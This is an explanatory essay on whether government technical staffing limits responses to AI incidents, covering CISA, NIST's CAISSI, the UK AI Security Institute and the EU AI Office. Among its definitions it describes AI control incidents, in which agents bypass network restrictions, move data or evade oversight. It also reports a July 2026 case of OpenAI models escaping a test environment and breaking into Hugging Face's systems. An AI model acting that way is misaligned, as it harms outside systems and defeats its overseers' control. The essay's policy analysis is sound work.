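# Technical staffing in government and the response to AI incidents

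## What responding to an AI incident requires of a government

Governments have long kept teams to help when a cyberattack hits a hospital network or a power company. In the last few years, some have begun to plan for related emergencies in which an AI system is attacked or causes damage. Handling one takes technical staff who can read system logs, recover evidence from a compromised machine, test how an AI model behaves, or work out whether a treatment plant is safe to restart. It also takes lawyers, officials with legal powers and a company willing to hand over its records, and it is not obvious which of these a government will run short of first. Dedicated AI response teams are so new that most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity agencies, mainly in the United States but also in the United Kingdom and the European Union.

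Building the capacity to respond to AI incidents has been US federal policy since July 2025, when the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, put the plan's section "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" on the opening slides of a workshop on 14 May 2026. The section says that AI is spreading fast enough to make planning for failures prudent, and that the way to plan is to add AI to the response doctrine that agencies and companies already follow. It assigns much of the work to NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce, which hosted the workshop. NIST is to ensure that AI is covered by standards, response frameworks and the equipment of response teams, such as the "fly-away kits" of packed gear that a team takes to a victim's site.

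More than 400 people from government, industry and academia took part in the NIST workshop, and in November NIST published its account as Internal Report 8621. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the NIST bulletin announcing the report, lists the work still to do: updating the response guidelines, helping model developers prepare, improving monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and settling who is responsible for what. The list does not cover how many people a government would need for any of this work.

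The workshop had "AI" in its title and the report has "SI". On 29 September 2026, between the two, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order defines SI as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That includes ordinary prediction and recommendation software, so an "SI incident" is the same thing as an "AI incident". AI companies, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that outdoes the best human minds. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Agencies have complied unevenly. Giella found a State Department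 page that presents an initiative as work on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California has told its own agencies to keep the old term.

### Attacks, misuse and malfunction

Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. In the first, AI is the object of an attack. They took their working definition from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an industry partnership run by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The definition is much like that of any other cyberattack. It covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of other systems it enables, or of the information stored on them. Examples include model theft, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and prompt injection (inserting instructions into text the system will read).

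In the second category, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without anyone having broken the system's security. Examples of misuse include a criminal getting a model's help towards a bioweapon and a state running hacking operations through multiple accounts with an AI provider. Examples of malfunction include a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions and a system failing while it is running critical infrastructure.

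Some cases fall between the two. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a talk on NIST's main incident response guide, SP 800-61, Nelson (2026) observed that AI can be the target of an attack, a means of deception (by writing better phishing emails, for example) or a force multiplier that runs a whole campaign by itself. When criminals use an AI agent to break into a hospital that runs ordinary software, the hospital's responders may never see the AI. Raunak and Cihon's scheme would class this as misuse, and therefore as an AI incident, even though every task it creates at the hospital is conventional.

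The second definition also requires that harm happened. That is too narrow for questions of staffing, because someone has to investigate before anyone knows whether there was harm. A better definition of an AI incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, or in which the system's use, malfunction or unintended action causes harm or nearly does.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, introduced a narrower term, "SI control incident", or AI control incident. In such an incident, AI agents, meaning systems that can act on their own to pursue a goal, take "significant uninstructed actions" that break the operator's limits on the task or get round human oversight. It can happen in development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss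 is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of becoming one.

An event is a control incident if the agent's action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to do it. If the agent followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in a web page, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed, and the main cause is an ordinary attack. The two can look identical from outside, for example when an agent has copied files to a server it had no reason to contact. Responders can't tell which one happened, or whether there is an attacker to pursue, until somebody has read the logs.

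The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, described control incidents more loosely in its announcement, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Its examples are agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data, or exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. Both descriptions cover events far less serious than "loss of control", which the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses to mean human oversight failing to constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. A government would have little to do in an ordinary year if it planned only for loss of control, but it might be constantly busy if it looked into every control incident.

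### Who would act

In the United States, the work would fall to several bodies. CISA is the civilian agency that helps others defend against cyberattacks and recover from them. NIST houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced AI. It was called CAISI until the autumn of 2026, and the US AI Safety Institute before that. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center advises, among others, the people who defend national security systems and military contractors.

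The British counterpart to CAISSI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the UK government. The nearest equivalent to CISA is the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations respond to cyberattacks. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems on the market. Sector regulators everywhere also encounter AI as a component of the cars, medical devices, banks or power grids they already oversee.

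For cyber incidents the United States has at least sketched a division of labour. In CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, the work runs along four lines:

- CISA leads "asset response", which means helping victims protect their systems.
- The Justice Department and the FBI lead "threat response", the pursuit of whoever did it.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.
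- The victim leads its own response. If the victim is a private company, the federal government typically plays no part in this line.

None of the four leads is a body that tests AI models. That may not matter much when a model is stolen, since the theft can be investigated like any other. It matters a good deal in a control incident. Nobody attacked anything, so the FBI may have no intruder to look for, and responders need to find out why the agent acted as it did and whether it would do so again. CAISI could join the group that coordinates the response to a significant incident, because other responding federal agencies may take part, but it would not be a lead. Specialists have not settled who should do what. NIST held a panel on roles and responsibilities "in the era of AI Agents" at its May workshop, and it still listed the question as future work in November.

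### The stages of a response

NIST, NSA and CISA sort their ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. All ten are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices are therefore fairly explicit about what companies should do, but readers have to piece together the government's role from other documents and, in places, infer it.

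Preparation is mostly the company's job. The company decides what an agent may access, restricts its network connections to approved destinations, and builds and rehearses the mechanism for stopping it. The agencies advise companies to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A government prepares by writing guidance, running exercises and keeping its plans current. CISA is required by statute to keep the national cyber plan current. A government can also test models in advance, so that someone in public service has already seen how a system misbehaves. This testing requires skill in model evaluation, which means designing tests that reveal what a model can and will do, and knowing how far to trust the results.

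At the detection stage, the company monitors its agents and checks that the monitoring works. A government can monitor only its own networks, and even there it may have logs that it can't use during an attack. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants federal agencies to design their logging with this problem in mind. For everything else, the state waits for a report, and then someone has to judge how serious the incident is and whether it is linked to others reported recently. CISA changed its reporting form in November 2026 to help analysts set priorities and spot attacks that might be linked, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). Under the agency's draft plan, national arrangements begin to apply at level 2 of a severity scale, and an incident becomes "significant" at level 3,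 so this first judgement helps determine whether those arrangements apply.

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, notes that in many cases a conventional process picks up an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident, and only analysis of the cause points to the AI. The first official to handle it may therefore be an ordinary cyber analyst. At this stage, the government needs people who can analyze logs and who know enough about AI systems to notice something odd and pass it to the right person.

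Once the response begins, the company preserves the evidence, works out what happened and shuts the activity down. The state helps other victims, including any outside organisation whose systems the agent entered, and pursues any culprits. Both jobs need forensics, the recovery and reading of digital traces. According to the Japanese AI Safety Institute, AI makes forensics harder because models, data and external services depend on one another in tangled ways, the model's reasoning is opaque, and investigators may be unable to reproduce a fault when the model behaves probabilistically. The institute grades systems by whether people can observe them and whether they can control them. People who can control a system but can't observe it tend to overreact, because they don't know which part to switch off. Good investigators therefore also help the company by allowing it to shut down less.

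Some incidents will have effects beyond computer systems. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that manipulate physical machinery or carry out unauthorised financial transactions. CISA's draft plan covers only the cyber part of an incident and relies on the federal agency responsible for each sector to supply expertise on that sector. Governments need this sector engineering as well as the other skills, because neither can replace the other. For example, being able to read an agent's logs doesn't qualify someone to tell a grid operator which breaker is safe to close.

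The agencies list only one practice for recovery, which is for the company to verify and strengthen its containment before it lets agents resume work. The practice is voluntary, so companies do not have to show a public body that the fix holds. A government that wanted to check would need evaluators with access to the same model in the same setting. When the victim is a federal agency, CISA's draft makes that agency responsible for leading and resourcing its own response, so it has to rely first on its own technical staff.

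Reporting an incident means coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. In the United States, a pending rule under a statute known as CIRCIA would require operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. The rule was not written for AI. It missed its expected dates of October 2025 and May 2026, and according to Mascellino (2026), *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, it was still awaiting White House review in November. The government's role in reporting is to coordinate, getting the right facts to the right agencies, companies and foreign governments in time for them to act.

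The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguished incident reporting from incident response in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another talk at the NIST workshop. Reports go from company to authority after the event, while response happens in real time and in both directions. The Forum warned governments against assuming that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability". Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping such mandates light. The point still seems right to me, because a reporting rule increases the number of reports without adding people to read them.

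### When staff is the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the stage that limits a process's total output, so adding capacity at any other stage does not increase output. Suppose an office receives forty incident reports a week and employs ten analysts, each of whom can close three cases a week. The office closes thirty cases a week, so the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 260 after half a year.

Staffing is the bottleneck here. With thirteen analysts, the office would close 39 cases a week and the backlog would still grow. With fourteen, it could close 42, enough to keep up with new cases and reduce the backlog by two a week, which would clear a backlog of 260 in two and a half years. Clearing it sooner would require hiring more analysts or borrowing people temporarily. Extra people whom an agency can bring in quickly are called surge capacity.

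If an office receives forty cases a week but companies hand over usable records for only twenty, it can close at most twenty, because analysts have nothing to analyse without logs. If each analyst can close three cases a week, seven are enough to close those twenty. Even with a hundred analysts, the backlog would still grow by twenty cases a week. Hiring helps only while the office has more cases with usable records than its analysts can close.

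Real offices are more complicated than this. Spare analysts can press companies for records, so extra staff may loosen the second limit a little, as may a legal power to demand the records. Incidents also differ enormously in size. If one big case ties up five of the ten analysts for a month, the other five close fifteen cases a week, and the backlog grows by a hundred in four weeks. An office with enough people for an average week can therefore have far too few for a bad one. The same question of whether staff, records or legal power was the limit applies to the AI control incidents disclosed in July and August 2026.

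Arguments about government staffing use four different measures. Headcount is the number of people who work in an office. The vacancy rate is the share of approved posts that are empty. Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year. Output is the work the office gets done, measured, for example, by the number of cases closed or the days taken to close one.

The vacancy rate is the most misleading of these measures. Suppose the invented office has fourteen approved posts and ten analysts. Its vacancy rate is 29%, which reflects a real shortage. If the government then abolishes the four empty posts, the rate falls to zero, but the same ten analysts face the same forty reports and the backlog still grows by ten a week. The rate also leaves out teams that no government has set up, which matters for AI incidents because much of the capacity to respond to them has never existed.

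Attrition can show a loss of capacity that headcount and vacancies do not. Suppose an office has ten analysts who each close three cases a week, and it immediately replaces three who leave. Headcount is still ten and no post is empty, but if each newcomer closes only one case a week while learning the job, the office closes 24 cases a week instead of 30.

Output comes closest to what the public cares about, but output alone doesn't show why it is high or low. Seven analysts working at full capacity could close twenty cases a week, and so could fourteen who spend half their time waiting for logs. Distinguishing the two requires data on both output and staffing, and ideally a record of what happened to one when the other changed.

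Agency headcounts can also mislead because they include all staff. Policy advisers, lawyers and administrators are necessary to a response, and an agency without them would struggle to obtain records or warn the public, but they don't do the forensic, engineering or evaluation work. If records are plentiful, an agency of a hundred people, ten of them analysts, closes thirty cases a week, the same number as an office of only ten analysts.

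## Five views on whether staff is the limit

People who follow government response to AI incidents disagree about why it might fall short. Some blame a lack of technical staff, and some think counting staff is a mistake. Others point to how governments hire, to the companies that hold the records, or to the help that outsiders and AI tools could give. Hardly anyone has addressed the question for AI incidents in general. Most arguments concern one body, usually CISA or the EU AI Office, and apply to AI incidents only to the extent that that body would handle them.

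### There are too few technical people

Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee make this case about CISA. Their senior member told a subcommittee in June 2026 that the latest AI models can find and exploit software flaws (Thompson, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Thompson argued that defending against this takes close work between government and companies, and that CISA is the only part of the federal government with the expertise and relationships to lead it. The agency has lost more than 1,000 people since early 2025, about a third of its workforce. Thompson worried that losses there and across government had left the country "without the personnel necessary to address this significant threat".

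The argument depends on relationships as much as on skill. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said the cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to give threat intelligence to. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy under President Obama, said CISA would normally help the White House understand how threats are changing, but now lacks "the bench strength". Axios also noted that some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts. If they were right, restoring the old headcount wouldn't be enough.

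The worry extends beyond Democrats. Gene Dodaro ran the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, until he retired at the end of 2025. That December he told senators that CISA had been improving and that "we'll live to regret it" if the government eased off, according to FedScoop's *Outgoing GAO chief warns of ‘taking our foot off the gas’* (2025). He was concerned about the load on the remaining staff, who would have to help election officials before the midterms and protect critical infrastructure across the country. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, called the loss of a third of the staff "obviously untenable".

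Nobody who holds this view has measured the damage. In August 2026, James Walkinshaw, Thompson and three other House Democrats asked the GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's services. They acknowledged in their letter that "little is known about the impact of these workforce reductions" (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026).

In Europe, the argument for more staff starts with the AI Act. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, called the AI Office "massively understaffed" when about 30 of its people were implementing the Act. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, wanted more than 200. He pointed out that the UK's institute had five times the EU's capacity and no law to implement, and that the Commission had promised 200 people to enforce its rules on online platforms. Those comparisons make the office look small, but neither is an estimate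 of how much work the AI Act creates.

Risto Uuk, who leads European policy work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, pointed to the office's workload. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, some with legal deadlines, and he told Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* in autumn 2025 that "There needs to be more staff to carry out these tasks". The office has since grown to more than 140 staff, according to the Commission's count in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In May 2026, Voss and four other members of the Parliament still warned the Commission that the office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks.

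### Headcount is the wrong measure

CISA's acting director gave the House committee a very different answer in January 2026. Gottumukkala (2026) wrote in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security* that CISA needed a workforce that was "more capable and technically skilled", not more people.

In this view, Congress gave CISA the job of defending federal civilian networks and helping others protect critical infrastructure, but the agency took on other work over time. Republicans often cite its contact with social media companies about false posts on elections and Covid-19, which they regard as censorship. If the people who left were doing work of that kind, the argument goes, the country's defences lost nothing, and a few highly technical hires could leave the agency stronger than before.

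Whether staff losses limit the response depends on who left. Kristi Noem, who then oversaw CISA as Secretary of Homeland Security, defended a proposed budget cut by telling Congress that the reductions were "in the areas where it got off mission", as MeriTalk's *Noem Sheds Little Light on Proposed $491M of CISA Cuts* reported. Checking that claim requires a list of the posts lost and what the people in them did.

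Republican members backed the narrower mission. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in his opening statement that CISA was "not a policy think tank, nor a messaging agency", but also that keeping the agency's experts must remain a priority (*Chairman Garbarino Opens Oversight Hearing with CISA, TSA, and S&T*, 2026). Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, was more enthusiastic and told Gottumukkala that he was "doing more with less".

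At the hearing, Walkinshaw asked whether CISA had analysed how many people it needed. Gottumukkala replied that "capability is measured by outcomes, not headcount", and Walkinshaw answered, "Okay, so there is no analysis", according to Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA's acting chief over major staffing cuts* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported Gottumukkala saying that CISA helped more than 4,000 victims of cyberattacks and triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025. Judging the agency by its outcomes requires a comparison, and totals for a single year can't show whether the smaller agency did better or worse than the larger one.

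He also said that CISA's "natural attrition" had been between 6.5% and 7.5%, below a federal average of about 9.25%. Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee repeated the comparison in *Homeland Republicans Examine Responsibilities of CISA, TSA, & S&T* (2026). CISA lost a third of its staff in a year, so the "natural attrition" figure must leave out most of the people who left.

The administration has since shifted its position. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, told a House panel "We don't have the personnel" and asked for about 600 more people, according to The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee* (2026). In September, *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Gottumukkala's successor, Nick Andersen, also says CISA must staff up. Mullin kept part of the older argument. He does not want to replace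 everyone who left, and said "I don't want to put bodies in position" when the agency needs talent and partnerships with state and local officials.

Mullin has given conflicting figures for CISA's staffing, which suggests that the analysis Walkinshaw asked for is still missing. The Record reported that he told one hearing the agency probably needs around 2,800 people and had about 2,200, which would make it nearly four-fifths staffed. Smalley quotes him the same month describing it as "about half-staffed".

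### The hiring system is at fault

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump, agrees that the federal government lacks technical people but mainly blames how it recruits. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which the institute published in March 2026, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood write that rules for ordinary civil service posts make agencies rank candidates rigidly and meet interview quotas, and that strong protection against dismissal makes managers reluctant to hire. They also point to salaries, which are capped at about $250,000, half or less of what the median software engineer earns at a leading AI company. Experts who leave industry for government may also have to sell shares in the companies they know best.

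Agencies can already bypass much of the hiring procedure for technical AI roles, because the government has given them "direct-hire authority" until 2028. Salvador and colleagues concede that this helps an agency choose among candidates but does little to attract them. Their argument therefore depends less on paperwork than on pay, ownership rules and the low prestige of government work. They do think budgets matter, and would have Congress spend $50 million on the salaries of fellows in the US Tech Force, a scheme that places technologists in agencies for a year or two. But they hold that money for ordinary posts on ordinary terms would leave many of the posts empty.

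The British government deliberately freed its AISI from much of the usual bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, told Transformer that this let it act like "great startups within government". AISI could pay more than typical civil service rates and, for many technical roles, hire people of nearly any nationality. The EU AI Office has to recruit EU citizens on rigid pay scales, and according to Uuk, hiring takes so long that candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

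However, AISI also started with £100 million, over double the AI Office's €46.5 million, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of freedom from that of money. Even with a looser hiring process, the AI Office might not find enough candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality is very small.

Hiring rules also affect who joins, and a few senior people can matter more than dozens of junior ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the office for having neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it began work. In less than three months, the UK institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies.

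### Access and legal power come first

When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company, the company has the logs and the model, and it may be the only party that knows about it. On this view, extra investigators won't help until officials have a way to access the logs and the model.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the AI Act tries to solve this. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself and ask for access to it, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order remedies, up to taking the model off the market. A developer that withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. Before August the office could only ask. Christoph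 calls the power to demand documents "the foundation of the enforcement architecture", because without reliable information the office can't tell whether a developer is meeting its obligations.

The United States has no equivalent. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026) write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that no federal rule requires a company to report an internal incident. They think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, and those state laws require little more than a summary anyway. What officials learn therefore "depends on voluntary disclosure".

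European officials were no better informed. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A larger AI Office would still have learned of it from the blog.

Access to models matters as well as access to records. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Axios reported that CISA did not have Mythos at first either, although other US agencies did. An agency can look short of skill when it simply hasn't seen the model. A reporting law would not have fixed this for CISA, since the other agencies got access without one.

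Christoph accepts that staff matter, as do Covino and colleagues. Christoph describes the AI Office as badly short of resources for its mandate and thinks qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. Covino and colleagues want federal and state agencies to get better at receiving, verifying and assessing reports. The legal article *AI Regulation* argues more generally that disclosure works only when an agency has the expertise to identify the information it needs and check it. Covino and colleagues, like Christoph, are best read as arguing that powers come first because staff have little to work on without them.

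Legal power also has limits, since it works best against a company that runs its own model and keeps the logs. If somebody downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and runs it on a private machine, the developer has no logs to hand over.

### Governments can borrow or automate the expertise

The strongest argument for automation is about speed. At a House hearing in June 2026, Sandra Joyce of Google said AI would let attackers exploit "slow patch cycles, beleaguered security teams and human response time" (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). If Joyce is right, hiring more analysts helps less than it seems to, because a team of forty may react no faster than a team of ten. Google proposes an "autonomous defensive control loop", a system that finds, ranks and fixes weaknesses and keeps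 watch without waiting for a person at each step.

Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who runs the software security company Corridor, told the hearing that AI models can help with large security rewrites, cutting the time from years to weeks and the cost from millions of dollars to thousands. Both witnesses work for companies that offer this kind of technology. They were talking mainly about finding, fixing and preventing software flaws, which is a different job from working out why an AI agent exceeded its instructions.

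Cable said that developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos. Automated discovery had produced far more work than the people fixing the flaws could handle, so in the short run AI tools may instead increase the need for staff.

CISA officials describe a more modest use of automation. Lauren Wind, CISA's acting deputy chief technology officer, said the agency was automating parts of human resources, contracting and finance so that analysts could concentrate on things like malware. A colleague said they were "still kind of in [their] infancy", according to CyberScoop.

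Governments could also borrow people. Salvador and colleagues propose a Tech Force Reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their jobs in industry. Other proposals would move whole functions out of government. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, wants AI developers to pay for oversight from private regulators that governments license, and the policy writer Dean Ball and the nonprofit Fathom have developed their own versions, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recounts. *Regulatory Markets* argues for looking outside government because statutes, regulations and court decisions are poor instruments for controlling AI systems, and governments that tried to regulate them have almost always turned to technical standards bodies. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* would leave the technical expertise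 to the private sector and keep the power to grant and withdraw licences in public hands.

California has begun to try this with a law on "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test advanced models before release, as Albergotti reported in September (*US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, 2026).

AI Frontiers objects to letting developers choose their own verifiers and would rather require them to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have money at stake when they assess a risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends giving model evaluations to outside institutions such as RAND, but says that "no institution, public or private, has done frontier evaluation at scale", so a government can't yet borrow that expertise. These plans are for checking models in advance, and sending the same people into a live incident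 would be a further step.

Even the industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, does not say that government can do without its own experts. Its head, Chris Meserole, asked the June hearing for stronger partnerships and more information sharing. But when a member asked which agency should vet new models, he praised the staff of CAISI and said of such partnerships that "it is hard to do that without relevant expertise".

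### Which views fit together

Much of the disagreement goes away once each claim is matched to the step in the process it describes. The hypothetical office from earlier, for example, receives forty reports a week and has ten analysts, each of whom can close three a week.

- If the office has usable records for all forty cases, it needs four more analysts, and Thompson and Voss are right.
- If it has the money for four more analysts but cannot recruit them, the fault lies where Salvador and colleagues say it does.
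- If ten of the forty reports concern matters outside the office's legal mission, ten analysts are enough, as Gottumukkala claimed for CISA.
- If companies hand over records for only twenty cases, the office already has more analysts than it can use, and it needs the powers Christoph describes.
- If an AI tool lets each analyst close four cases, or another employer lends the office four people, it can keep up without hiring anybody.

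Each of these views could be true of a different office, or of the same office in a different year. Some can be true at once. An office can be short of analysts because it can't recruit, which is why Uuk complains about both slow hiring and too few staff. Other views conflict at any given time. Ten analysts can't be both too few and too many for the same forty reports, although they can go from too many to too few when a new law brings in the missing records. Christoph fears roughly this for the AI Office, whose new powers could bring in more than its staff can handle.

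The views contradict each other on two points. Thompson claimed that the government lacks the people it needs, while Gottumukkala said that CISA had "the staff that we need". Mullin has largely conceded Thompson's point for CISA. The second disagreement is over whether tools or contractors can replace permanent staff, since some think that only permanent staff can direct them.

### Where the views part

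If an agency has too few people, it should be leaving tasks undone even when it has the records it needs. For example, reports may go unread, legal deadlines may pass, or victims may ask for help and not get it. If Gottumukkala was right, an agency's core work should have no such backlog, or the backlog should shrink once staff drop their side tasks. If access is the limit, technical staff should have time to spare while they wait for documents and models.

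An agency can lose staff and still have enough people. CISA, which lost a third of its workforce in about a year, comes close to a test of whether staff is the limit. If Thompson and Dodaro's argument is right, its core services should have become slower or more limited since then, perhaps after a delay, as companies stop calling contacts who have left. If Gottumukkala's is right, core services should have held up and only the abandoned work should have shrunk. Rising threats complicate the comparison, since an agency could handle more incidents than before and still be falling further behind.

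The dispute is over why posts stay empty. If hiring rules are to blame, funded posts should stay empty even when an agency is trying hard to fill them, and bodies with more freedom over pay and procedure should fill similar posts faster. If the cause is a lack of money or political will, recruitment should pick up soon after the budget and approvals arrive. Neither explanation covers much about people who leave. Andersen told Congress during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security that six members of a threat-hunting and incident response team had resigned in a single day (The Record, *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*). Faster recruitment won't help much when a team is losing people at that rate.

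If outsiders or AI tools can do the work, an agency's output should rise while its own headcount stays flat, and borrowed experts should arrive in time to help with an incident. Sceptics expect the gains to stop early, when the agency runs out of permanent staff who can direct the outsiders and check the results. Both views could be right about different tasks. Someone can quickly check whether reports were sorted correctly or a known flaw was patched, but may not be able to quickly check a judgement about whether an AI agent acted on an attacker's instruction.

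The last question is whether more staff would help without access. The EU comes closest to testing this, because the AI Office gained its powers in August 2026, when the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people. If access was the limit, those same people should soon be getting documents and models they couldn't get before. If staff was the limit, the office should leave its powers largely unused or let the replies pile up unread. Unused powers wouldn't be enough to show that staff was the limit, though, because the Commission might also hold back for political reasons. The United States is instead adding staff at CISA, while companies still have no federal duty to report an incident involving their internal models. If Covino and colleagues are right, the new recruits will know no more about such incidents than the companies choose to tell them.

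## Staff numbers at the public bodies for advanced AI

A government that needed someone who understands how advanced AI models behave would turn first to AISI in the UK, the AI Office in the EU or CAISI in the US. Together they employ perhaps 400 people, many of them policy advisers, lawyers and administrators. That total includes a guess for CAISI's staff.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI is the largest of the three. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. By mid-2026 it had approximately 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a job notice for a new head. If both counts are right and cover the same kinds of staff, the institute shrank by about a fifth while its technical share rose from about a third to at least half. Either count may include contractors or people on loan, so the drop may be smaller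 than it looks.

In May, the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a much lower figure of roughly 100 employees, which probably counts only technical staff. DSIT (2026), the department that houses the institute, put AISI's technical staff at over 100 in its July annual report. The AI minister gave the same number in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). "Over 100" could mean 101 or 140, so these figures don't show whether the team grew during the year.

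The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a budget of £66 million a year. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced a further £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. Even if spread over four years, that would raise the annual budget by nearly half. The institute can also hire some specialists without open competition, under exceptions set out in the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

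The institute tests leading models before and after release, tells officials what it finds, and does its own research on questions such as how to oversee a system that may not behave as intended. DSIT reported that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, or about one a month since it opened in November 2023. In April 2026 the institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

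That speed depends on companies' goodwill, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked AI developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. More evaluators would not have helped it test those models sooner.

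Meanwhile, AISI's responsibilities are growing. Narayan said in October that it would take "a significant role" in shaping technical standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff and suggest it should avoid becoming a research funder. AISI already funds some research through its Alignment Project, which has given grants to more than 60 research teams.

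### The EU AI Office

Only about half of the AI Office enforces the AI Act. The office had more than 140 staff when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, answered a question from the European Parliament in 2026. According to Agence Europe, she said that over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit had 36 people when the office's powers began in August, so either several had left or the two counts included different posts.

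The safety unit handles the risks of the most advanced models, and a second unit handles regulation and compliance. Together they had 71 people at the start of August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to open across both during 2027.

The office has missed a hiring target before. Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 the office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of more than 140 came months after that deadline. Either the office hired far fewer people than it planned, or others left while it was hiring.

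Its remaining staff have plenty to do. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) lists four main functions:

- enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models
- working with standards bodies and publishing guidance
- running the process that produces the code of practice for model developers
- commissioning and conducting research on safety

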